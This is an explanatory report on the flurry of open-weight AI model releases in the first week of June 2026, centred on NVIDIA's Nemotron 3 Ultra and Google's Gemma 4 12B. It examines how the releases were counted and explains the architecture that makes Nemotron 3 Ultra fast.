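# The week of more than 25 open-weight AI releases in June 2026, led by Nemotron 3 Ultra and Gemma 4 12B

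## What happened in the first week of June 2026?

In the first week of June 2026, companies in several countries published AI models that anyone can download and run on their own machines. The most prominent came from NVIDIA, Google and Ideogram. NVIDIA, the American chipmaker, released Nemotron 3 Ultra, a very large language model for software agents that carry out long tasks on their own. Google's Gemma 4 12B is a far smaller model that runs on a laptop and accepts images and sound as well as text. Ideogram 4.0 makes pictures from written descriptions. Researchers from Google Brain and the University of Toronto founded Ideogram in Toronto in 2023. A widely shared post on the Friday of that week counted more than 25 such releases and is the source of this report's headline figure.

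### What a company gives away when it opens the weights

A trained model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a much shorter program that does arithmetic with them. During training, an algorithm repeatedly feeds the model examples, measures the error in its output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. The weights stop changing when training ends, and they contain whatever the model has learned. Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion weights, usually written 550B, and Gemma 4 12B has about 12 billion.

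Most people only use a model through a company's service, which runs the model on the company's computers and returns answers without sharing the weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a test report by the UK government's AI Security Institute, defines closed-weight models as those with private parameters, which users can reach only through interfaces that the developer controls, and open-weight models as those with parameters that anyone can download, run and modify.

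The difference matters because the developer of a closed model can reprice it, alter it or switch it off, and sees what its customers send. Someone with a copy of the weights depends on nobody for any of that. Ideogram (2026) listed the practical gains in its press release: a business can fine-tune the model, meaning train it further, on its own product images, and keep the data, the altered weights and every request on its own hardware. Researchers get access to the model's internals as well, including the gradients, which indicate how each weight would have to move to change a given output. A closed image service normally returns a finished picture and nothing else. The press release is sales material, but on this point it hardly needs checking, since these abilities follow from having the file. (Some companies do offer fine-tuning of closed models as a service. The resulting weights stay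 with the company.)

Open-weight is a weaker claim than open source, and people have confused the two since at least 2023. Young (2026), in *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?*, writes that Meta became one of the first large companies to release a model's weights when it published those of LLaMA, with the code to run it, in February of that year. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objected that the licence prohibited commercial reuse. Its own definition of open-source AI, according to its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, requires developers to supply, along with the weights, the code that prepared the data and trained the model, all the training data they can legally share, and a detailed description of the rest. Users must be free to use, study, modify and share the result for any purpose.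 When volunteers tested the definition, OLMo, from the American institute AI2, and a handful of other models passed, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed.

The argument for requiring so much is that someone who has only the weights can adjust the model's behaviour, but cannot find out what it was trained on or build it again. Young reports that many developers find even this definition too lax and think a truly open-source model must include its training data, while others doubt that anyone can practicably distribute datasets that large.

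Real releases do not fit neatly into the Initiative's comparison chart, in which an open-weight model comes without training code or a dataset. NVIDIA published training recipes and large datasets with Nemotron 3 Ultra and calls the model "fully open", although in the same announcement it promises only "much of" the training data pipeline. Google's launch post for Gemma 4 12B offers weights and tools but does not mention training data. "Open-weight" is therefore the safer word for the whole group. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, a survey of about 1,500 open language models, consider it the most precise term available and apply it to any weights on the main download site, whatever the licence. Used this way, the word means only that the weights can be downloaded. Google's licence and Ideogram's differ on whether a business may use them for free.

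### Tokens, active parameters and checkpoints

A language model handles text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. To write, it uses all the tokens so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. A long answer takes thousands of these calculations, which is why engineers measure speed in tokens per second and companies charge by the token. A model's context length is the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once.

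The amount of arithmetic in each pass depends on the model's design. A dense model uses every weight to process every token. Gemma 4 12B is dense, as Susano Pinto, Steiner and colleagues note in *Gemma 4 12B* (2026), Google's guide for developers. Nemotron 3 Ultra is a mixture of experts, which means it contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. It uses 55B of its 550B weights for each token, and these are called the active parameters.

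The other 495B parameters still have to be in memory, because the next token may use them. Total parameters therefore determine how much memory a model takes up, and active parameters determine how much computation it does per token. An older model in the same family as Gemma 4 12B has 26B parameters and activates 3.8B of them per token, according to Google's *Gemma 4*. It does roughly a third of the 12B model's arithmetic but takes more than twice the memory. The 12B model would suit someone with a small laptop, while someone with memory to spare might prefer the 26B model for its speed.

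A checkpoint is one saved set of weights. Developers usually train a language model in two broad stages and may publish a checkpoint from each. After the first stage, learning from bulk text, they have a base model, which is good at continuing a passage and unreliable at doing what a user asks. Further training to follow instructions, reason and use tools turns it into a post-trained model. NVIDIA lists four checkpoints for Nemotron 3 Ultra:

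- the base model
- the post-trained model, at 16 bits per weight
- the post-trained model again, compressed mostly to NVIDIA's 4-bit number format, NVFP4
- a separate scoring model, which rated answers during training

Google likewise offers versions of Gemma 4 12B from before and after instruction training. One model can therefore have several entries on a download site, which complicates counting releases.

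### Open models in the spring of 2026

Before the week began, Chinese developers led in open-weight models but trailed the best closed ones. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, published its ranking *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) on 30 April, and the top ten open-weight models all came from laboratories in China. The best two, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro, scored 54 on the firm's combined benchmark index, against 60 for OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5. A year earlier the gap had been about 13 points. The two highest open models from outside China were Google's and NVIDIA's. Estimates of how many months open models lag behind closed ones vary. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at four months on average on 29 May. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found a lag of about eight months for one leading Chinese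 model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, while the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report suggested two. CAISI's longer figure deserves to be taken seriously partly because it fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that are not public, so a developer could not have picked or prepared for them. Chinese models also led in downloads, with 1.15 billion in total by March 2026 against 723 million for American ones, according to Lambert and Brand.

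### From Monday to Friday

Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, announced Nemotron 3 Ultra on Monday 1 June, in a keynote speech at the Computex trade fair in Taipei. Some accounts give the date as 31 May because the speech was scheduled for 11 a.m. in Taipei, which was 8 p.m. on Sunday in California. Huang spent most of the speech on a new generation of data-centre systems and a chip for Windows computers that run AI agents at home. He spoke only briefly about the model. According to NVIDIA's summary, he promised answers up to five times faster than those of leading open models, at about 30% lower cost.

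Nemotron 3 Ultra was not yet available to download, but its weights were due on 4 June, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra becomes the smartest open US model*. Artificial Analysis, an outside firm, had already tried the model by arrangement with NVIDIA. Its *Nemotron 3 Ultra launch announced* (2026) ranked the model first among American open-weight models but behind Kimi K2.6.

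On Wednesday 3 June Google released Gemma 4 12B. It joined a family that was already two months old, though headlines that shortened the name to "Gemma 4" gave the impression of a new generation. *Introducing Gemma 4 on Google Cloud* (Seroter, 2026) announced the family on 2 April in four sizes: two small models for phones and similar devices, a 26B mixture of experts, and a dense 31B model. The June model is between the phone models and the 26B one in size. Its main novelty is that Google removed the encoder, a separate network that most models use to process pictures or sound first.

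Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* also reported that Gemma 4 models had passed 150 million downloads. The new model launched that day, so almost all of those downloads must have been of the four older models. The figure is not a count of users. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, counts any request for a model's files as a download, and Lambert and Brand warn that automated test systems and repeated requests inflate the totals, especially for small models. The figure is still a useful sign that developers had taken up the family quickly.

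Ideogram published its model on the same Wednesday. The company was already known for images with legible, correctly spelled lettering, a long-standing weakness of image generators. Version 4.0 was the first of what it calls its frontier models to have open weights, which anyone could download that day from the code-sharing site GitHub. Ideogram claimed that the release brought open image models level with closed ones in quality. It also said that governments and regulated businesses that avoid Chinese models could now use a strong open one from a company based in Toronto and San Francisco.

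NVIDIA released the Nemotron weights at 6 a.m. Pacific time on Thursday 4 June, on Hugging Face and on ModelScope, another site for sharing models. It offered the model through hosted services for customers without the hardware to run 550 billion parameters. Once the final weights were out, Artificial Analysis confirmed Monday's ranking in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra released* (2026). NVIDIA also released two smaller models that morning. One transcribes speech in about 40 languages and regional variants, and the other, with 4B parameters, checks text and images for unsafe content.

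The figure of "25+" comes from a list of the week's open releases that Victor Mustar, who posts as Victor M (@victormustar), published on Friday 5 June, with Nemotron 3 Ultra and Gemma 4 12B at the top. Mustar has been Head of Product at Hugging Face since 2021 and is well placed to notice new models, since so many appear first on the company's site. Mustar also advocates for open weights, stating on a personal website that they let anyone "build, host, and compete", and Hugging Face benefits when more companies publish there. This doesn't make the number wrong, but it began as an enthusiast's tally, and the total depends on whether models or checkpoints are counted. NVIDIA's Thursday releases alone amount to three models, or at least six checkpoints.

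## Were there really more than 25 models, and what were they?

Mustar put the week's total at "25+" but named only 16 models, two of which came out in the last days of May, before the week began. A follow-up post added one more model, Holo-3.1-4B, and a set of quantized Gemma 4 checkpoints, which store existing weights in fewer bits. The named models don't add up to 25 unless checkpoints are counted. The figure could still be right, because there were certainly other releases, and Mustar may have had them in mind.

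### The list, with dates

The table covers the 16 models and the one from the follow-up. Dates show when the weights were released, not any earlier announcement, and a dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

| Model | Developer | Kind | Size | Licence | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | NVIDIA | Text | 550B (55B active) | OpenMDW 1.1 | 4 June |
| Gemma 4 12B | Google | Text, with image and sound input | 12B | Apache 2.0 | 3 June |
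| Ideogram 4.0 | Ideogram | Images | — | Ideogram's own | 3 June |
| Step-3.7-Flash | StepFun | Text, with image input | 198B (11B active) | Apache 2.0 | 28 or 29 May (early) |
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | Liquid AI | Text | 8.3B (1.5B active) | LFM Open License 1.0 | 28 May (early) |
| Mellum2 | JetBrains | Text and code | 12B (2.5B active) | Apache 2.0 | 1 June |
| Higgs Audio v3 TTS | Boson AI | Text-to-speech | 4B | Non-commercial | 4 June |
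| dots.tts | Rednote | Text-to-speech | 2B | Apache 2.0 | By 5 June |
| Magenta RealTime 2 | Google | Music | — | — | — |
| Nemotron-3.5 ASR | NVIDIA | Speech recognition | — | — | 4 June |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | Baidu | Document reading | — | — | — |
| NAVA | — | Video | — | — | — |
| JoyAI-Echo | JD.com | Video | — | — | — |
| Bernini-R | — | Video | — | — | — |
| TripoSplat | Tripo AI | 3D | — | — | — |
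| Cosmos3-Super | NVIDIA | World model for robots | — | — | — |
| Holo-3.1-4B (follow-up post) | H Company | Operating software | 4B | — | — |

The sources differ by a day on when Step-3.7-Flash was released. The developer's announcement, StepFun's *Step 3.7 Flash* (2026), and Artificial Analysis' *Step 3.7 Flash* both give 29 May. NVIDIA also hosts the model, and its catalogue entry, NVIDIA's *Step 3.7 Flash* (2026), gives 28 May. Time zones probably explain the gap, because the entry's time stamp is just after midnight UTC on 29 May, when it was still 28 May in California. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-8B-A1B* (2026) appeared on 28 May. Neither model came out in the first week of June, though Step-3.7-Flash was only seven days old when Mustar posted and would fit a loose reading of "this week".

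Mellum2 only just qualifies. Its technical report appeared in May, but JetBrains put the model on Hugging Face two days later, on Monday 1 June, according to VibecodedThis' *JetBrains Open-Sources Mellum2, a 12B MoE Model Built for AI Coding Workflows* (2026).

### Developers, models or checkpoints

Counting developers gives the smallest total. NVIDIA made three of the 16 models and Google made two, so the original list has at most 13 developers, or at most 11 without StepFun and Liquid AI.

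Counting models gives 16, or 14 without the two early ones. Six of the 14 have a confirmed date between Monday and Friday: Nemotron 3 Ultra, Gemma 4 12B, Ideogram 4.0, Mellum2, Higgs Audio v3 and Nemotron-3.5 ASR. The dots.tts report is also from June. The evidence that the other seven came out that week is Mustar's list, which is decent evidence given Mustar's job, but it was wrong about two other models.

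Counting checkpoints instead of models gives a higher total. JetBrains' *Mellum2 12B A2.5B Base* lists six published checkpoints for Mellum2: two base models, from before and after the training that lengthened its context, and two stages each of an instruction-following model and a reasoning model. Nemotron 3 Ultra has four checkpoints, dots.tts three and Gemma 4 12B two. If each of the other ten models has only one, the 14 models have exactly 25 checkpoints. The match is probably a coincidence, since Mustar gave no sign of counting this way and some of those ten models may have more than one. Adding the two early releases raises the total to at least 31, because Liquid AI published a base and a post-trained model and StepFun offers its model in four number formats.

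Such a count combines different kinds of releases. StepFun's four versions are one set of weights at different levels of precision, and one of NVIDIA's four checkpoints is a scoring model that few users will run.

The list is also incomplete, since it omits the safety checker that NVIDIA released alongside Nemotron 3 Ultra. The host of a podcast episode on Audible includes MiniMax M3 and seven Microsoft models in a summary of the week, but doesn't say whether their weights are open. Someone looking for 25 open models from that week could quite possibly have found them.

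### Text: Step-3.7-Flash, LFM2.5 and Mellum2

StepFun, a Chinese developer, made Step-3.7-Flash by adding image input to an existing text model, Step 3.5 Flash. The model card, *Step 3.7 Flash*, describes a 1.8B-parameter encoder that converts images for a 196B mixture of experts, which uses about 11B parameters per token. The more novel feature is that when the model doesn't recognise something, it can run a visual search or write Python code to crop and enlarge part of the picture. StepFun reasons that a model of this size cannot store enough knowledge in its weights and should get better at looking things up. With search, it scored 79.2% on SimpleVQA, a test of factual questions about images. Kimi K2.6, which is about five times larger, scored 78.2%, though StepFun ran both tests.

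On SWE-Bench Pro, which asks a model to repair real software projects, StepFun measured 56.3%, up from 51.3% for the previous version. The model card calls this a second-place finish, but StepFun's own comparison table has four models with higher scores. Independent figures are more modest. Artificial Analysis' *StepFun* gives the model 19 on the firm's Intelligence Index, against 17 for its predecessor, and a speed of 113 tokens per second. StepFun advertises up to 400. (The 19 almost certainly comes from a later and harder version of the index than the spring scores of 54 and 60, so the two should not be compared.)

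StepFun also describes an "Advisor Mode", in which Step-3.7-Flash handles most of a task and calls a larger model only for difficult steps, such as planning or recovering from repeated failures. In StepFun's tests on another set of software repairs, this raised the score from 73.7% to 76.3% and the cost per task from $0.12 to $0.19. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.7% at $1.76 per task. The saving over Claude is large if it holds up elsewhere, but much of it comes from the small model, which scored within five points of Claude on its own.

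LFM2.5-8B-A1B, from the American company Liquid AI, is a much smaller model for laptops and phones. AI Beat (2026) reports that only six of its 24 layers use attention, the mechanism that lets a model look back over all earlier tokens. The other 18 use short convolutions, which combine each token with its near neighbours and so need no growing memory of the text. The previous version, from October 2025, already used this mixture. The new one differs mainly in its vocabulary and its training, which grew from 12 trillion to 38 trillion tokens.

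A model with few tokens for a script has to split words into tiny pieces, which slows it down and uses up its context. Liquid AI nearly doubled the vocabulary to 128,000 tokens without retraining the model from scratch. Each new token started as the average of the older pieces it replaced, and a short period of further training repaired the loss in quality. Thai text now needs less than a third as many tokens as before, while the count for English hardly changes.

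Small models store few facts and tend to make up the rest, so Liquid AI also rewarded this one during training for declining questions beyond its reliable knowledge. The company reports that the model's "non-hallucination rate" on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, rose from 7.46% to 63.47%. Of the questions the model didn't answer correctly, this is the share it declined instead of answering wrongly. Per 100 questions, that works out to about 7 right answers, 86 wrong and 7 declined for the old model, and about 9 right, 33 wrong and 58 declined for the new one. The number of right answers barely rose, and Qwen3.5-4B, which has half as many parameters in total, gets 17 right.

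The gains in tool use are also uneven. On simulated customer service for a telecoms company, the score rose from 14% to 88%, level with Qwen3.5-4B. On the equivalent test for a shop, it reached only 40%, compared with 72% for Qwen3.5-4B. Hugging Face's *LFM2.5 8B A1B MLX 8bit* lists the licence as Liquid AI's own.

Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mellum2 Technical Report* that JetBrains, which makes programming tools, needed Mellum2 to run as fast as Qwen2.5-7B, an older dense model, on a single H100, a common data-centre GPU. They first tried various dense designs, but none consistently beat Qwen2.5-7B while meeting that requirement. A mixture of experts did better, because it let them store 12B parameters while computing with only 2.5B per token. They then tested how many of the 64 experts each token should use. With two, the model responded about 1.5 times as fast as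 with eight, but its answers were worse, so they chose eight.

To save time, three out of every four layers attend only to the last 1,024 tokens, while the fourth attends to the full context. To improve training, an extra layer learns to predict one token further ahead. When the team tried this on a 14B test model, the score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, rose from 20.7% to 31.1%, though some other scores fell slightly and training took 7% longer. The extra layer can also draft tokens to speed up the finished model.

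Kojic and colleagues measured 5,179 tokens per second for Mellum2 on one H100 under heavy load, 21% more than Qwen2.5-7B, but found no difference with a single request at a time. In its announcement, *Mellum2 Goes Open Source* (2026), JetBrains promises less than half the inference time of similar-sized models. The report's speed tests don't support this. Mellum2's throughput was 79% higher than that of Qwen3-8B, the slower of the two models it was tested against, so it still took about 56% as long per token.

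Mustar's post compares Mellum2 with Qwen3-14B, which does not appear in the report's tables for the finished models. The closest rival in those tables is Qwen3.5-9B. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, the reasoning version of Mellum2 scored 69.9% and Qwen3.5-9B scored 68.3%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Mellum2 scored 57.6% and Qwen3.5-9B scored 81.3%. Kojic and colleagues call general knowledge the model's main weakness and attribute it to a training mix that favoured code. They recommend the model for programming, and their figures support that.

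The last training stage, reinforcement learning, also involved a tradeoff. It rewards the model for answers that a program can check. This raised the reasoning version's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 20.0% to 58.4%, but lowered its score on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, from 75.1% to 69.9%. JetBrains published the versions from before and after this stage, so programmers can choose the earlier one.

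JetBrains and Liquid AI both discouraged their models from using words like "wait", which models that learn to reason step by step often write when they reconsider. During an early run, the version of JetBrains's Mellum2 meant to answer directly began doing this in its answers. The team reduced the reward for correct answers that contained such words, and the average number of them in mathematics answers fell from 7.3 to 0.6. Liquid AI discouraged them because they tended to start loops in which the model repeated itself without finishing.

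JetBrains has since replaced the model with Mellum2.1. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, cites the October announcement.

### Speech and music

Mustar wrote that four labs had shipped text-to-speech models. The list has four audio models, but only Higgs Audio v3 and dots.tts turn text into speech. Nemotron-3.5 ASR transcribes speech, and Magenta RealTime 2 makes music.

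The two speech models represent sound in different ways. Higgs, from Boson AI, converts it into codes that a language model can predict in the same way as words. ComfyUI Wiki's *Higgs TTS 3* (2026) describes a tokenizer that divides speech into 25 frames per second and assigns each frame eight codes, one from each of eight numbered lists, so a second of speech becomes 200 codes. The tokenizer staggers the eight streams of codes in time so that the model can use some of a frame's codes to predict the rest.

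LMSYS's *Higgs Audio v3 TTS on SGLang-Omni* (2026) explains that developers can put instructions about emotion, style or sound effects directly into the text. LMSYS, which develops software for running models, also reports error rates below 10% in 100 languages. LLM Reference's *Higgs Audio v3 TTS* (2026) reports rates below 5% in 85 of 102 languages. These rates measure the share of words or characters that a listener, usually another program, would get wrong. They appear to come from Boson AI's own tests. Boson AI has since renamed the model, and its *Higgs TTS 3* limits the model to research and non-commercial use.

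dots.tts, from a laboratory at the Chinese social media company Rednote, represents speech as streams of continuous numbers, so its language model doesn't have to choose from a fixed list of sounds. In *dots.tts Technical Report* (2026), the developers argue that such a list limits what a model can express, especially in laughter, emotion and other sounds besides words. The drawback of continuous numbers is that small errors build up, because the model bases each new prediction on earlier ones that may be slightly wrong. A system with a fixed list limits this by rounding each prediction to a valid sound.

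The developers used three remedies. First, they trained the sound format to reflect words, emotion and speaker as well as raw audio. Second, they split the work between two networks. A language model determines what comes next, and another network produces the sound. The language model gets back only a summary of that sound, without the fine acoustic detail in which errors collect. Third, they trained the sound-producing network on its own mistakes so that it would learn to recover from them. Mustar's post presents dots.tts as the only model of its kind, which is doubtful because the report names VibeVoice, VoxCPM and other earlier systems that generate continuous speech.

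In its developers' tests, dots.tts had a word error rate of 1.30% in English on Seed-TTS-Eval, a voice-cloning test. This is very good, but the model card, rednote-hilab's *dots.tts-soar*, lists a slightly lower rate of 1.23% for Qwen3-TTS, though dots.tts sounds more like the speaker it copies. The gap in errors was wider in a test of 24 languages, where dots.tts averaged 6.8% and a system from MiniMax averaged 2.8%, but dots.tts matched the speakers' voices most closely. The model card reports higher error rates in languages such as Arabic, Hindi, Turkish and Vietnamese. It also rules out singing, although the report presents singing as an advantage of the continuous approach.

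### Documents, video, 3D and robots

The remaining models cover documents, video and 3D, and their benchmark figures are still unconfirmed. PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 recovers the text from an image of a page along with its layout, such as tables and columns. NAVA, JoyAI-Echo and Bernini-R are video models. TripoSplat works in 3D, and its name suggests Gaussian splatting, which represents an object as a cloud of soft coloured blobs that a computer can draw from any angle.

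Cosmos3-Super is a world model, which predicts how a scene will change over time. Robot developers can use such predictions to create practice situations that would be slow or dangerous to stage with real machines. None of these models competes with Nemotron 3 Ultra or Mellum2, so the week's total number of releases is a poor measure of progress in any one field.

### Was the week unusual?

There seem to be no weekly release counts for 2026, so nobody can say how far above average this week was. The total also depends on which models are counted. Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, and counting every upload would give more than 25 in any week.

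People who follow the field found the week busy. Raschka, a researcher who writes about the design of language models, called it a good week for open-weight models. The podcast host had expected a "crazy" week and described image models overtaking one another within hours. These are impressions from people who enjoy new releases, and neither said how many models come out in a normal week.

The surrounding weeks also look busy. Step-3.7-Flash and LFM2.5-8B-A1B came out within about a day of each other just before that week. On 28 June, in *Latest open artifacts (#22)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) highlighted Nemotron 3 Ultra and new models from Cohere, Zyphra and Poolside, but considered GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, the biggest story of that edition. They also wrote that a handful of mostly Chinese developers had dominated open releases a year earlier, and that many more companies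 around the world now publish models. If they are right, weeks with many releases should become more common without any special cause.

Computex explains some of the timing, but coincidence is a better explanation for most of the 16 models on Mustar's list. NVIDIA announced Nemotron 3 Ultra at Computex and probably planned its other releases around the event, but it made only three of the models on the list. StepFun and Liquid AI released theirs before Huang's speech, and JetBrains announced Mellum2 on the day of the speech without mentioning Computex. Microsoft also held its Build conference that week, which accounts for the seven Microsoft models.

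## How does Nemotron 3 Ultra produce text so quickly?

Speed was the main selling point of Nemotron 3 Ultra, the model at the top of Mustar's list. Much of that speed comes from keeping a far smaller record of long texts than a conventional model would. When few people are using it at once, it gains more from a small extra network that guesses several tokens ahead. NVIDIA claimed about five times the throughput of other open models. That holds for two of the three rivals in its test, on a task that suited Nemotron and with the rivals running on different software. Customers have seen closer to three times the speed of comparable models, though this varies a lot by hosting company.

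Language models write slowly mainly because, for each token, a GPU has to fetch the weights and a record of the conversation so far from its memory. With few users, the fetching takes longer than the arithmetic. Compressing most of the weights to 4 bits reduces the number of bytes to fetch. A busy server can also fetch the weights once and use them for hundreds of conversations. But each conversation needs its own record, and large records slow down every step and limit how many conversations fit on the machine.

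### The 108 layers

The model represents each token as a list of 8,192 numbers and passes it through 108 layers, each of which adjusts the numbers slightly. Raschka counts 48 Mamba-2 layers, 48 LatentMoE layers and 12 attention layers. The Mamba-2 and attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens. The LatentMoE layers, which contain nearly all the weights, process each token separately.

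Most of Ultra's layers alternate between Mamba-2 and LatentMoE, with an occasional attention layer. A standard transformer would use attention in place of Mamba-2. NVIDIA had already used the same pattern in Nemotron 3 Super, a 120B model with 88 layers, so Ultra is largely a scaled-up version of a design the company knew worked.

### A fixed-size memory

An attention layer turns each token into a key and a value, two short lists of numbers, and stores both in the KV cache. For every new token, it also computes a query, compares it with all the stored keys, and blends the values according to how well their keys match. The layer discards nothing, so the model can recover an exact phrase from hundreds of pages back. But the cache grows with every token, and the GPU has to read all of it to generate the next one.

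Ultra's attention layers are economical to begin with. Each has 64 query heads, which make separate comparisons, but they share two sets of keys and values with 128 numbers in each. At 8 bits, or one byte, per number, the cache grows at this rate:

12 layers × 2 sets × 128 numbers × 2 (key and value) × 1 byte = 6,144 bytes per token

A Mamba-2 layer has no such list. It has 256 heads, and each head keeps a grid of 64 × 128 numbers called its state. When a token arrives, the layer shrinks the numbers in the grid by a factor that depends on the token, adds the token's own contribution, and computes its output from the result. The grid is the same size after a million tokens as after one. At 32 bits, or four bytes, per number, the states take up this much memory:

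48 layers × 256 heads × 64 × 128 numbers × 4 bytes = about 403 MB per conversation

Dividing the size of the fixed states by the cache's growth per token gives 65,536 tokens, the length at which the cache becomes as large as the states. NVIDIA's technical report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), also puts the crossover at 64K tokens.

The released version stores the states at 16 bits, which halves their size to 201 MB. Rounding is riskier here than in a KV cache, because the model writes a key once but rewrites the state at every token, so errors can build up. When NVIDIA tried ordinary 16-bit rounding on Nemotron 3 Super, accuracy fell by about 1% and answers became 10% longer, which would have offset some of the speedup. Rounding up or down at random, with odds chosen so that the errors average out, almost eliminated both effects.

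The table shows how much memory one conversation needs in the released version. The last column gives the figures for a hypothetical model that replaces all 48 Mamba-2 layers with the same kind of attention.

| Length in tokens | KV cache, 12 attention layers | Mamba-2 states | Total | All 60 layers attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 50 MB | 201 MB | 252 MB | 252 MB |
| 65,536 | 403 MB | 201 MB | 604 MB | 2,013 MB |
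| 1,048,576 | 6,442 MB | 201 MB | 6,644 MB | 32,212 MB |

At a million tokens the hybrid needs about a fifth of the memory. At 8,192 tokens it saves nothing, and in a shorter chat the Mamba-2 states take up more room than the attention they replace. The design therefore pays off for agents that work through long tasks, and much less for someone asking a quick question. (Rival models have their own ways of shrinking the cache, so the last column doesn't describe any of them.)

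NVIDIA kept a few attention layers because a fixed-size state can't hold every detail of a long text. These layers let the model pass information accurately between any two tokens, according to NVIDIA's (2025) white paper on the Nemotron 3 family. This design seems to work, at least for looking things up. Ultra scored 94.7% at a length of one million tokens on RULER, a test of finding and combining facts in long texts, though NVIDIA ran the test itself.

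The Mamba-2 layers also made the models easier to extend to long texts, because they allowed NVIDIA to leave out the usual position signal. Most models add this signal because attention on its own doesn't account for word order, but it becomes unreliable in texts longer than those in training. Mamba-2 layers capture word order without it because they process tokens in sequence.

### What LatentMoE does

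In an ordinary mixture of experts, each chosen expert receives the token at its full width. A LatentMoE layer compresses the token first:

1. A router scores all 512 experts, using the full 8,192 numbers, and picks 22.
2. A learned matrix compresses the 8,192 numbers to 2,048.
3. Each chosen expert expands the 2,048 numbers to 5,120, applies a simple non-linear function and reduces them to 2,048 again.
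4. The layer adds up the 22 results, weighted by the router's scores, and a second matrix expands the sum to 8,192 numbers.
5. A shared expert, which handles every token at full width, adds its own result.

Each expert has two matrices of 2,048 × 5,120 weights, or about 21 million weights. There are 512 experts in each of 48 layers, so experts account for about 515B of the model's 550B weights. A token uses only 22 experts in each layer, which total 22B weights across the 48 layers. The rest of the model's 55B active parameters are in parts that every token passes through, such as the Mamba-2 layers and shared experts.

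The small active parameter count is a less useful guide to speed on a busy server. If 256 conversations each need 22 of a layer's 512 experts, that makes 5,632 selections, and hardly any expert goes unused. The GPUs then have to fetch nearly all 550B weights at every step, although each fetch serves 256 tokens.

Compressing tokens helps because GPUs can spend more time fetching experts' weights or moving tokens than doing the experts' arithmetic. *LatentMoE* (Elango, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an older model, Qwen3-235B, on NVIDIA's GB200 hardware. With few users, fetching the weights takes longest. An expert would need to receive about 1,400 tokens at a time before arithmetic became the limit, but a server set up for quick replies gives it a few hundred. With many users, communication is the limit because tokens have to move between experts spread over many GPUs. The paper calculates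 that this takes nine times as long as the experts' arithmetic, though the ratio assumes peak hardware speeds and covers only the expert layers. When NVIDIA measured Ultra on tasks with long inputs, this communication took 15% to 20% of the total running time, which is substantial but much less than the ratio might suggest.

Making tokens four times narrower cuts both workloads to a quarter. Elango and colleagues tested a model that kept this full reduction. With 5.9B active parameters, it roughly matched the accuracy of a conventional model with 8.1B. They recommended using the reduction to make room for more experts instead, with four times as many in total and about four times as many per token. In a 73B test model, this raised the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, from 48.3% to 52.9%, and the average on coding tests from 52.0% to 55.1%. Ultra uses the recommended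 version with the same fourfold compression, which was the most that a smaller test model could take without losing quality.

LatentMoE improves accuracy at about the same speed. On two H100 GPUs, the recommended version was 12% slower than a conventional mixture of experts when handling a single request. With 4 to 128 requests, it ranged from 4% faster to 6% slower. Raschka points out that compressing and expanding the tokens takes extra work, so a fourfold reduction in width doesn't make even the layer four times as fast.

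One indirect argument that it saves time is that a conventional model would have to be larger to be as accurate. Elango and colleagues estimate that a conventional model with a trillion parameters would need another 350 billion to match its accuracy, and would then run between 1.24 and 3.46 times slower. They got the 350 billion from a curve fitted to the test scores of six much smaller models of a different design, and the speeds from NVIDIA's private simulator. It is plausible that an equally accurate conventional model would be slower, but these figures are too uncertain to rely on.

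### Guessing several tokens ahead

The model normally needs a complete pass through its layers to produce each token. When it has few users, a GPU can check several tokens in one pass in little more time than it takes to produce one, because it fetches the weights only once. Speculative decoding therefore has a small draft network guess the next few tokens. The full model checks them all in one pass, and the software keeps the guesses before the first wrong one. Wrong guesses waste time but don't lower the quality of the text, because the full model has to confirm every token.

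NVIDIA trained the draft network as part of Ultra, whereas some systems use a separate small model for the drafts. The method, multi-token prediction, is also behind Mellum2's extra layer. Ultra's draft network has one attention layer and one mixture-of-experts layer. It starts from the full model's internal numbers and runs once for each guess. NVIDIA also found that training this way raised the benchmark results of a model with 8B active parameters by about 2.4% on average.

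Later guesses in a draft tend to be worse, partly because the draft network learns from correct text but in use has to build on its own earlier guesses, as jianyuh explains in *Deep Dive into Nemotron 3 Ultra*. NVIDIA addressed this with a final extra round of training. It froze the main model, gave the draft network a mixture of its own earlier outputs, and trained it to reproduce the main model's probabilities for every possible next token.

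With seven guesses at a time, the extra training raised the average acceptance length, the number of tokens gained from each check, by 4.5%, from 4.39 to 4.58. The gain was fairly even across subjects, but the lengths themselves varied much more. The finished network averaged 5.45 tokens on code but only 2.94 on role-play, where the next word is harder to guess. Qwen3.5-397B also averaged 4.58 overall in the same test, so drafting can't explain much of Ultra's lead over that model.

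Mamba-2 complicates drafting. With attention, the software can undo a wrong guess by deleting the last entries in the cache. With Mamba-2, each guess changes the state itself, so the software has to save a copy at every draft step and restore the one from just before the first wrong guess.

The speedup from drafting depends on how busy the server is. With a single user and six guesses at a time, NVIDIA measured 2.89 times the speed of the same model without drafting. The extra round of training added only a few per cent, although a guide to the model from Lambda, a cloud company, attributes the 2.89-times speedup to it. When the model generated practice answers for reinforcement learning, which involves many requests at once, five guesses worked best and gave 1.46 times the speed without drafting.

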